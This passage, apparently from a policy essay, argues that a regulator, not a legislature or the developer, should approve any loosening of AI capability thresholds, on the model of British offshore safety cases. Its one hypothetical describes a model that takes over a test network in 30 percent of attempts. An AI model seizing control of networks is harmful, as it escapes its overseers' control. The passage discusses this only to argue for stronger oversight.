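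Someone must also revise thresholds as models and tests change. A legislature is usually too slow, and a company has a reason to loosen a threshold that its new model has just crossed. Britain's offshore rules offer a better arrangement, in which an operator needs the regulator's acceptance before making a material change to its safety case. An AI law could let developers tighten their thresholds immediately but require approval to loosen them. If a model took over a test network in 30 percent of attempts and its developer wanted to raise the limit from 20 to 50 percent, the developer would have to hold the model back until the regulator agreed.
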